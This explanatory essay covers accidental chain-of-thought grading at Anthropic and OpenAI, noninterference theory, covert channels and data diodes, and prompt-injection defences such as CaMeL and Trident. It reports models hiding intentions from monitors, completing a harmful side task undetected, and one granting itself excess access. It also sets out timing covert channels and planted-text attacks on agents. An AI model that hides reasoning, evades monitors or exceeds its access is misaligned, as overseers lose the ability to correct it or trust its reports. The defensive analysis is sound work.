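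Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims only that models generally have to write out reasoning that takes many successive steps. An elaborate secret plan would therefore probably leave traces in the text, but a simple decision might not.

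A reasoning trace is useful only while the model has no reason to write it for an audience. An employee who keeps a private work diary may note that she skipped a safety check. If her bonus starts to depend on the diary, she may keep skipping the check but stop recording it. OpenAI found in experiments that models can also learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving when training puts strong pressure directly on the chain of thought.

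### What Anthropic disclosed

The earliest case concerned Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, began reviewing Anthropic's risk report on the model that August. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that this might not be true.

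In the final report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, and "internal miscommunications" on the subject became clear only through METR's questions. The problem had so far gone unrecognised for at least three months after Opus 4's release. Anthropic changed its practice for newer models, and in December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a note to Opus 4.5's system card, the document published with the model, clarifying that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

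Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that a technical error had let the model's reasoning influence the reward in fewer than 0.01 per cent of training *episodes*, the scored attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning. The affected episodes all involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate share came late in training.

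Anthropic disclosed the larger error on 7 April 2026, in its risk assessment of Mythos Preview. In about 8 per cent of that model's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculates the reward had access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic added that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but did not give the percentage of episodes affected for either model.

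Anthropic's descriptions of the two errors do not explain how it found them. It seems not to have noticed the larger one before it released Opus 4.6, since that model's system card mentions only the smaller. On 10 February, in its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. In April, it repeated the sentence with "generally" added.

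### How much the exposure mattered

The 8 per cent figure measures how often the reward code had access to the reasoning, not how often the reasoning changed the score. For example, a program that checks only the total in a spreadsheet would ignore the reasoning. But Anthropic acknowledges that some rewards came from preference models, which score the quality of a response. Such a model could easily give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning shows that it took a shortcut.

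Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing it. In one relevant test, a model is told to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of runs with long chains of thought, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. Opus 4.6 had already shown a similar change, mentioning the side task in its reasoning in 26 per cent of runs, compared with 74 per cent for Opus 4.5.

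In February, Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 might have picked up this reticence from training examples that contained earlier models' reasoning, or from its own habit of sometimes thinking aloud in its answers. The larger error could also be a cause, and so could greater ability, because a more capable model may control its writing better. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

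Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6 hid information in its choice of words. It trained one copy of the underlying model on 11,000 of Opus 4.6's mathematical solutions with the original reasoning, and another on the same solutions with the reasoning paraphrased. If the wording had carried a hidden code, paraphrasing would have destroyed it and the second copy should have done worse. The two scored about the same on competition mathematics. This is good evidence against a hidden code, at least in mathematics. But the test would not detect a model that had learned to leave out thoughts that would be penalised, and penalising what a model writes is more likely to cause omission than a code.

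### The argument over Anthropic's processes

The main published critique is *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research ("CoT" means "chain of thought"). Redwood is less concerned about Mythos Preview than about later models. Developers will judge the safety of those models partly by tests that must stay out of training, and will leave more of the work to AI systems that may be careless or untrustworthy. A company that cannot keep one field out of the reward may also fail to keep those tests out, and would then trust misleading results.

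Redwood's critique thanks Anthropic for disclosing the errors and doesn't treat them as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It also concedes that protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority, because Anthropic's risk assessment depends little on reading it. One of the critique's writers suspects that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do mainly because of ordinary training on answers, rather than accidental exposure. That training could affect the reasoning too, because the models don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering.

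Anthropic's own verdict is close to Redwood's. It rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but concedes that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and that working this carelessly would not be good enough for more capable models.

The remaining disagreement is over how avoidable the mistake was. Redwood estimates that a few hours' work would have exposed the larger error in Opus 4.6, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable check on new training tasks in a couple of weeks. These estimates deserve caution, because Redwood calls its own picture of events inside Anthropic wild speculation. The history still supports Redwood's view. After METR's questions in 2025, Anthropic knew that its staff could be wrong about what the training did. It changed the practice, but any checks it had did not keep the larger error out of three models.

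Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI then disclosed that it had made it too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect the mistake, scanned past training runs and found that some had exposed the reasoning of several recent models to the models used as graders. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of episodes. OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely, because the exposure had no easily measured effect on the scores and its measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant.

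Redwood mostly agreed, but explained why a small effect is hard to rule out. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one of every thousand exposed episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those episodes. If 1.5 per cent of episodes are exposed, the model is penalised in 15 episodes in a million (Redwood's figure is ten times too high). Average scores would hardly change, but a large developer trains its models so extensively that the model might still learn to stop mentioning it. Redwood put the chance that OpenAI's models had learned to suppress something of this kind at roughly 3 per cent. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's smaller error, which was tiny but concentrated on misuse and the end of training.

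### How the reasoning gets to the reward code

Anthropic has described the cause only as a technical error, but ordinary software design can produce such a leak. Training software typically keeps each episode as one record containing the task, the reasoning, the tools the model used and the final answer. One program displays the record to engineers, another searches it for cheating, and the reward code scores it. Only the first two need the reasoning, but the simplest design passes the whole record to every program, so the reasoning stays out of the reward only if the reward code ignores it.

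An engineer might add a set of office tasks and want a model to grade them. To turn each record into text for the grader, she uses a function that a colleague wrote for debugging, which prints everything, including the reasoning. The grader can read the extra text, so nothing crashes. Training runs normally and the scores rise.

Redwood guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Under such an arrangement even careful teams will eventually slip. If *n* teams each write reward code and each has a probability *p* of including the reasoning by mistake, the probability of at least one leak is

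1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 200 separate pieces of reward code and a 1 per cent chance of error in each (invented figures), it is 87 per cent.

### Finding a leak

Redwood's simplest proposal is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8 per cent of episodes are exposed, about eight of the samples should contain reasoning, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 4,000. Whoever reads them has to know that reasoning should not be there, and the confusion over Opus 4 suggests that not everyone did. The method would probably miss rare errors. If 0.01 per cent of episodes are exposed, 100 samples have only a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 samples.

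A program can check many records for this mistake. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a record and calculating the reward again. If the reward changes, the reasoning must have influenced it, unless the grader is itself a model, which may give different scores to identical text. In that case, the test has to compare the change with this normal variation, and it can miss a weak influence.

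A marker like the one in AIOpsShield, the telemetry filter described earlier, would avoid that difficulty. A developer would put a random string into the reasoning and search for it in everything the reward code receives. This would find an exposure even when the score stays the same, but not when another program has summarised the reasoning or turned it into a number. Using both tests would cover more cases, and a developer could require every new set of tasks to pass them before training starts.

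### Making the leak harder to create

Tests can catch this mistake, but a stricter design can prevent it by keeping the reasoning out of the reward code. In programming, a *type* specifies what a piece of data contains. A developer can define one type for the full record and another, for grading, that has no field for reasoning. If the reward code accepts only the grading type, and a single, well-tested function produces data of that type, the engineer with the office tasks cannot pass on the reasoning by reusing her colleague's function, because her code never receives it.

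Types alone are a weak barrier in Python, the language most AI developers use, because Python does not enforce declared types at runtime. The training software can create a stronger barrier by saving the reasoning in a separate database and running the reward code under an account that cannot read that database. As with the database tools for AI agents, the restriction then no longer depends on every program following it.

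Keeping reasoning and scores in separate stores slows some work. An engineer investigating a strange score needs a viewing tool that can read both stores and show the reasoning beside the score. Programs that search the reasoning for cheating also need access to it, and their results need the same protection as the text. If a monitor gives each chain of thought a suspicion score and the reward code subtracts that score, the model is being trained on its reasoning even though the reward code never reads the text.

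Hiding the reasoning field from the reward code doesn't help when the model reasons in its answer, which the code has to read. It also doesn't undo the effects of earlier training. Anthropic starts training new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, and this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also selected some of those transcripts using filters that could see the chain of thought. A new model could therefore learn to omit such content from its reasoning even if its own reward code never saw any reasoning.

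Monitoring results can also influence training through the staff who read them, much as A/B tests influenced ChatGPT. When early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as the model giving itself more access than it should have, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised them. To avoid merely teaching models to pass its checks, Anthropic does not train on its monitors or repeatedly adjust a remedy until the monitors stop flagging the problem. Instead, it turns a problem found by a monitor into a small fixed test, develops the remedy against that test, and takes the remedy's training data from different situations. For subtler problems, it also wants to understand the cause before it intervenes, so it has left some known behaviour alone, including models' occasional attempts to report suspected wrongdoing to outsiders.

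## One-way data links and the theory of strict separation

Keeping a model's reasoning away from the reward code blocks one path by which a monitor can change what it monitors. Computer scientists have defined what blocking every such path would mean, and engineers have built links that come close to doing so, mostly for armed forces and nuclear plants.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition. In one of its examples, people with different security clearances share a computer. A clerk with a low clearance should learn nothing about what a general is doing on it, so the general's commands must have no effect on what the clerk's screen shows. Goguen and Meseguer call users like the general "invisible" because they can see without being seen. A perfect monitor would be invisible in the same way to the system it watches.

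They describe a computer as a machine whose state changes with each command. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from any users, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with all the observer's commands deleted. Let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*. In this slightly simplified notation, the observer does not interfere with the others if

out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*), *u*)

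for every sequence *w* and every user *u* other than the observer. A "user" can also be a program or a piece of equipment. If a valve counts as a user, what it "sees" is the signal it receives, so the condition covers everything the system does to the world around it. One sequence in which a read makes a difference to anyone is enough to break it.

### A counter and three ordinary features

Suppose a machine holds a number that starts at zero. An operator can send "add", which raises the number by one, and an observer can send "read", which returns it. If the operator sends one add, the operator sees 1, whether or not the observer sent three reads first.

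Nobody can test every possible sequence of commands, so Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives conditions that can be checked one command at a time. The designer must show that a read changes nothing the operator can see. Any two states that look the same to the operator must also give the operator the same output, and still look the same after any further command. Together, these conditions guarantee that reads do not affect what the operator sees, however long the sequence. The counter meets them because reads never change the number.

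Real systems have more parts than this. The table shows what happens when the designer adds one common feature at a time and all the commands arrive at the same moment:

| Version of the counter | Three reads, then one add | The same without the reads |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The operator sees 1 | The operator sees 1 |
| With a log of commands that the operator can view | 1, and four log lines | 1, and one log line |
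| With a queue that handles one command a second | 1 after four seconds | 1 after one second |
| With a shared limit of three commands a minute | 0, because the machine refuses the add | 1 |

All three additions break noninterference, though the log does so harmlessly and most operators would want it. Hiding the log from the operator would restore the equality in theory. This works only because Goguen and Meseguer allow a machine unlimited memory, which they call a "convenient fiction", whereas a real disk can fill up.

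The queue causes a failure only if "what the operator sees" includes the time. A designer who leaves the clock out of the model would approve this machine and miss the delay. The shared limit creates a small version of the problem in OpenAI's December 2024 outage, when telemetry requests blocked the engineers' commands.

A designer can fix the last two versions by giving the observer a separate allowance and fixed time slots. The slots have to stay empty when the observer has nothing to ask, because letting the operator use them would make the operator's speed depend on the observer again. Half the machine's capacity may therefore sit idle.

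*Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, suggests that the definition of noninterference may be too strict for real systems. In one example, a machine scrambles a secret message with random bits before an outsider sees it. The outsider learns nothing, but the machine still fails the definition because the bits on his screen would have been different without the message. The same problem arises in monitoring, where an extra log line violates noninterference just as a closed valve does. Noninterference is useful for finding paths from an observer to a system, but someone still has to judge which ones matter.

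### Lampson's list of leaks

Finding all the paths is hard. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The *confinement problem* is how to stop that program from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson was concerned with secrecy, but his examples also apply to monitors, because a program that can pass information to a person or another program can also influence what the recipient does next.

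In one of Lampson's examples, the confined program only reads files. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The confined program opens a certain file to send a one and leaves it closed to send a zero, and an accomplice tries to write to the file and checks whether the system refuses. They use two more files to signal each other when to look. In another example, the program varies its load on the computer, and the accomplice watches how fast everything else runs. Lampson called paths like this second one *covert channels*, meaning channels "not intended for information transfer at all". He pointed out that any effect on the system's speed, however small, can carry a message reliably with a suitable code.

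A program that never called another program could not leak data, but Lampson considered requiring this "quite impractical", since even reading a file involves the operating system. He thought designers could block the leakage paths one at a time. For example, the system can give the confined program its own copy of a file that someone else wants to change. But he doubted that anyone could list every path in even a moderately complex system. If blocking a covert channel took too many resources, he suggested limiting how much data it could carry.

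### The data diode

On a network link, engineers can avoid the search by removing the return path. A *data diode* is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A firewall restricts traffic with software rules, which people can get wrong. According to Scott's *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a diode enforces its single rule by physically disconnecting either the transmitting or the receiving connection. The manufacturer Waterfall Security puts a laser on the plant's side and an optical receiver on the other, so an attacker who took over every computer on the receiving side would still be unable to send light back.

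Armed forces and power plants use one-way links for opposite reasons. An army lets unclassified reports into a secret network but wants to keep secrets from getting out, so the link protects the reader. A power plant sends its readings to an office network but wants to keep commands from coming in, so the link protects the sender. In both cases, nothing may travel from the reader to the sender. A diode that only let data out of the plant would have prevented the Hatch shutdown.

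US nuclear guidance favours one-way data links. *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announces the current revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Regulatory Guide 5.71. The guide describes acceptable ways to meet the security rules, and plants may use others if they can justify them. A public draft with the same title (NRC, 2022) gives an example with five security levels. Equipment for safety and security functions sits in Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow only outwards from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, preferably over hardware that cannot carry anything back.

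The draft also warns that a diode alone is not adequate protection. An attacker can bypass it with a tampered component from a supplier, a portable drive, a wireless connection or a visit to the site. Under the draft, equipment at a lower level should be able to start communication with critical equipment at a higher level only by exception, with a full justification and a risk analysis. Any such exception is a return path, so a plant that grants one gives up strict separation at that point.

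Many of the guide's controls come from NIST SP 800-82, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to securing industrial control systems, which also treats one-way gateways as one layer of defence among several. Coleman, an executive at the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, recommends them in similar terms. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, also accepts analogue signals as a one-way method of separating a plant's operation from its monitoring and diagnostics. Its approach saves equipment by letting the two sides share sensors, but a fault on the monitoring side must not be able to disturb the sensor's signal.

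### What a one-way link gives up

Computers normally confirm that a message has arrived by sending back a short *acknowledgement*, and the sender repeats any message that goes unconfirmed. A diode blocks acknowledgements, so the sender cannot tell which records arrived, but it can send each one several times. If the link loses one record in a hundred at random, sending three copies reduces the loss to about one in a million. But if the receiving computer is switched off for an hour, all three copies of any record sent during that hour are lost, and the sender cannot detect the loss. If the records are numbered, the receiver can detect the gap but cannot request the missing records.

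The reader also can no longer query the plant directly. Suppliers work around this with a replica, a server on the office side that holds a copy of the plant's data and answers queries. Waterfall Security promises that users get the same data they would get from the live servers. That can be true only of data the plant already sends. An engineer who wants a measurement that isn't copied, or wants readings every second instead of every minute, has to get someone inside the plant to change the settings.

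A diode also prevents remote repair. Under the NRC's draft, an operator updating software behind a diode has to make sure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody alters it on the way in. Somebody may carry the update in on a portable drive, which the draft lists as one way to get round a diode. The plant still receives instructions from outside, but much more slowly and with more chances to inspect them.

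### How an acknowledgement carries a message back

Even if a link lets only acknowledgements return, and each contains nothing except "received", the reader can still signal through its choice of when to send them. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, analyses how a hostile program in a secret network could signal to an accomplice in a less secret one by delaying its acknowledgements.

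Suppose the reader sends 100 acknowledgements a second, each in its own slot of 10 milliseconds. It sends one early in the slot to mean zero and late to mean one. Each acknowledgement then carries one bit, so the link carries up to

100 × log₂ 2 = 100 bits a second.

A 12-character command such as "open valve 7" takes 96 bits at eight bits a character and would take about a second to send. If the accomplice's clock were precise enough to distinguish four positions in the slot, each acknowledgement would carry two bits and the rate would double.

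Kang and Moskowitz's own scheme has no fixed slots. An early acknowledgement takes the shortest possible time, say 10 milliseconds, and a late one takes twice as long, so sending ones slows the channel down. Let *N*(*k*) be the number of different messages that take exactly *k* steps of 10 milliseconds. Each message ends in either a zero, which took one step, or a one, which took two, so

*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − 1) + *N*(*k* − 2).

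This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The channel therefore carries log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per step, or about 69 bits a second. If the program also uses delays of three, four and more steps, the rate rises towards 100 bits a second, the worst case that Kang and Moskowitz calculate.

The channel works only if hostile software on the sender's side monitors the timing and acts on it. Without such software, a reader can still do harm by withholding acknowledgements. The sender's messages then fill the buffer between the two, and the sender has to stop and wait.

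### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz wanted to keep acknowledgements but make them nearly useless for signalling. Their device, the Pump, sits between the two sides and holds a queue of up to *n* messages. When a message arrives, the Pump stores it and sends the acknowledgement itself. It delivers the message separately and waits for the reader's acknowledgement, which it does not forward. If the Pump keeps its queue in permanent storage and numbers the messages, a crash loses no messages.

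The reader could still signal by letting the queue fill up, because the Pump then has to wait for the reader before it can accept another message. The Pump therefore delays each acknowledgement by a random amount and adjusts the average delay to match the reader's recent speed. A slow reader makes the sender slow down, so the queue rarely fills. The random delay has no fixed maximum, because a reader could otherwise send a noise-free signal by waiting longer than that maximum.

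Kang and Moskowitz estimate that this divides the worst-case rate by *n*. A queue of 50 messages would cut 100 bits a second to 2, so sending "open valve 7" would take 48 seconds. The estimate is partly a judgement, because they found a full analysis too complicated for a reader who signals by changing the average delay, and wrote that they "feel" the bound still holds. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) later modelled the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback.

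A channel with a low rate can also be dangerous. Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to judge the threat. If the two hostile programs have agreed beforehand what a signal means, a single bit can start an attack, so 2 bits a second is enough.

The Pump also passes the reader's average speed on to the sender by design, so an overloaded dashboard could slow down the system that reports to it. A system that must never wait for its monitor has to drop records when the queue is full, and so loses the reliability that acknowledgements were meant to provide.

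### Beyond the wire

A perfect diode stops any data from travelling back through it, but it still transmits a planted sentence outwards, just as it would a temperature reading. In Tenet's Ghostjacking demonstration, a diode between Cloudflare's firewall log and the AI agent would have made no difference, because the agent changed the DNS records over another connection. A diode also would not have kept users' ratings from changing ChatGPT, because OpenAI's managers could have read the ratings through it and released the same version.

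People also respond to what they read. An engineer in the office who sees that a pump is overheating will phone the control room. Goguen and Meseguer leave out whatever users learn outside the system. But they write that their approach applies to systems with manual parts, so a designer could include the engineer and the telephone in the model. The plant would then fail the test the first time a reading led to a call that changed something, and only a monitor that nobody acted on would pass.

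Rushby's version of the theory fits monitoring better, because it allows influence through named intermediaries. His main example is an encryption device in which a message can reach the network only through the part that encrypts it, while the address takes a separate bypass. In a power plant, the equivalent rule would be that the office can affect the equipment only through the control-room staff. Formally, an office action may make a difference to the equipment only if the staff act in between. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at such rules was incorrect. He also argues that Haigh and Young later made a mistake in their method for checking such rules, and he had a computer check his own proof.

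Such a rule specifies who may pass influence on, but not whether they should. Rushby calls specifying what the intermediate parts must do "a separate problem". If the engineer believes a forged maintenance report that came through a flawless diode, and persuades the control room to close a valve, every step obeys the rule. An AI agent in the engineer's place would also obey it, even if it accepted forged repairs as readily as the agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested. Some designers therefore put another boundary inside the agent, between a part that reads and a part that acts.

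## Dividing an AI agent into a part that reads and a part that acts

A language model receives its instructions and evidence in the same form. When an operations agent investigates a fault, software joins the developer's instructions, the engineer's question and the retrieved log lines into one sequence of *tokens*, the word fragments the model processes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, blames this mixing for prompt injection. Developers can put tags around the log lines, but the tags are tokens too, and the model may ignore them.

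### One model reads, another plans

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A *privileged* model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

Suppose an engineer asks for a summary of the latest errors. The privileged model requests the log. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name, so the privileged model never reads the log. The privileged model then has the quarantined model summarise $VAR1. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the engineer on the privileged model's instruction.

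Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model may pass on an answer from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer belongs to the set. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and one mistake that lets untrusted text through defeats its purpose.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes another gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

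### CaMeL: a plan written before the evidence arrives

The same paper introduced CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which also checks the values that the quarantined model returns. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A plan for restarting a faulty server might look like this:

```
log = read_log("checkout")
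server = ask_reader("Which server is failing?", log)
restart(server)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called *capabilities*, to every value. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The log contains outsiders' text, so the server name extracted from it also counts as untrusted. A sentence planted in the log can change that name, but it cannot add a line to the program. Before the restart, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. A policy could refuse any server name that came from a log, or require the engineer to confirm it.

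This protection costs completed tasks. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival design, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks for AI agents:

| Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 0% |

The completion figures come from runs without an attack. *SecureClaw* (2026), another rival, reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. Rivals have little reason to get the best results from CaMeL, so these scores may understate how many tasks it can complete, but both teams found a large loss in task completion.

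The policies provide much of CaMeL's protection against attacks, but they also account for much of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests on one model in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with policy checking off. Turning it on blocked every attack, but far fewer tasks succeeded. With the checks off, the separation between the models could also fail. When a user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

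A fixed plan works poorly for fault-finding, because each log line an engineer reads determines where she looks next. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes the same objection to fixed plans in software engineering. *Trident* introduces a test called ReplanInject, in which nearly every task depends on what the agent reads along the way. CaMeL completed fewer than 10 per cent of these tasks even without an attack. With GPT-4.1, it stopped 574 of 1,215 runs by refusing a tool call because the call depended on outside text, although it contained nothing from the attacker.

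When a fixed plan does suit the job, Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT can check it before it runs. In one example, a security team requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeLoT checks every route through the plan, and if any route skips the approval, it sends the plan back to the model to correct. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only on reaching that step, perhaps after hours of analysis.

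### Six patterns and a rule of thumb

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six ways to restrict what an agent does:

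| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | The contents of an action, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
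| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | The values the reader returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values, where no policy stops it |
| Context-minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Which action the request leads to, but much less of the reply |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent be able to do no more than two of these things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval.

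An operations agent that reads web logs and repairs production servers has all three properties in Meta's test. An operator could split it into one agent that reads the logs but changes nothing and another that makes repairs but never sees the logs. Each would pass the test, but the split works only if the first agent cannot pass an attacker's text to the second in a written report. Sentry's own agent passed on such text when it repeated a forged repair to a coding agent.

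### A report of nine bits

Suppose an online shop runs 16 services. Its reader model examines the logs and fills in a form with three boxes: which service is failing, which of eight classes of error it shows, and which of four levels of severity applies. The controller rejects anything else. The form can carry at most

log₂ 16 + log₂ 8 + log₂ 4 = 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 bits,

so there are 512 possible reports. *Trident* counts the influence of untrusted text in the same way. In *L3M* (2026), a similar reader may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", which is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

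The acting part receives only the form. It can restart a service, restore its previous version, give it another machine or call an engineer about it. With 16 services, that makes 64 possible actions, so even an attacker who completely controls the reading part can only choose among them.

This stops most of the attacks described earlier. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, agents added an attacker's software source or weakened a security setting. Neither action is on the list of repairs, and the form has no box for naming a software source. The DNS change in Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration would also be impossible. Unlike AIOpsShield, the form does not depend on finding every log field that an outsider can fill, because a hijacked reader still has only three boxes to tick.

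The attacker can still choose the most damaging of the 64 actions. *L3M* concedes the general point, that "a wrong no is still wrong". The attacker can make the reader report a critical fault in the payment service every few minutes, so that the acting part keeps restarting the service while customers try to pay. He can also have a new release withdrawn along with the security fix it contained, or make the reader tick "minor" during a real attack.

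The number of bits in the reports is a poor measure of harm, which depends mostly on which repairs are on the list. One report a minute adds up to 12,960 bits a day, but an attacker gains little from them if every listed repair is mild. An operator can allow one restart per service per hour and then call an engineer. Ordinary code can also check the service's error count before a restart, though an attacker who can cause errors can raise that count.

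The form also omits details that some repairs require. Suppose payments fail because a bank's security certificate has expired. The log includes the bank's name and the expiry date, but the form can record only a severe connection error in the payment service. The acting part restarts the service, which does not help. If two services are each waiting for the other, the form can record only one of them. A new kind of fault must be entered as "other", and the only sensible response to that is to call an engineer.

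A fourth box listing 1,000 known configuration settings would safely restore some of this detail. It would add about 10 bits, enough to identify a bad setting but not to write a sentence. Free text can go to the engineer without passing through the acting part, as in Willison's design, but the attacker's words then reach a person who can authorise repairs.

### Letting the evidence change the plan

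*Trident* tries to recover some of the ability that CaMeL lost. Its planner never reads untrusted text, but it can query a reader model, within a budget, using questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. A third model writes the rules for the task from the user's request before any model reads the evidence, and ordinary software checks every step.

If the administrator budgets β bits for answers and σ bits for feedback about whether steps succeeded, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action, with the model's random choices and the user's decisions held fixed. With both budgets at zero, outsiders' text cannot affect the plan, which is a form of noninterference. But useful work takes many bits. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of answers, depending on the model, and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. Even 19 plus 5 bits raise the limit to nearly 17 million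 courses of action. In the main tests, the researchers set the budgets too high to stop anything, so they credit their results to the rules, the user's review and keeping text from the planner.

Those results are much better than CaMeL's. *Trident* completed 54 to 74 per cent of ReplanInject tasks under attack. Between 3.4 and 4.8 per cent of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything, and none did if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. A run cost 10 to 24 cents, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an unprotected agent.

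*Trident* did worst on the tasks most like incident repair, the 18 in which the text determined which actions to take. It completed only 22 to 41 per cent of runs on these tasks when under attack. The attacker's request looked like one more legitimate step, so the user had to spot it.

### How often people catch a bad action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

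Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers knew they were in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so engineers may take more care with their employer's servers. But Anthropic chose plainly dangerous commands, whereas a forged repair is meant to look sensible.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested something closer to that. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right. Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe:

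| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement linking the action to earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing people the evidence helped a great deal. The further gain from linking the facts could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each version. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost one unsafe request in four.

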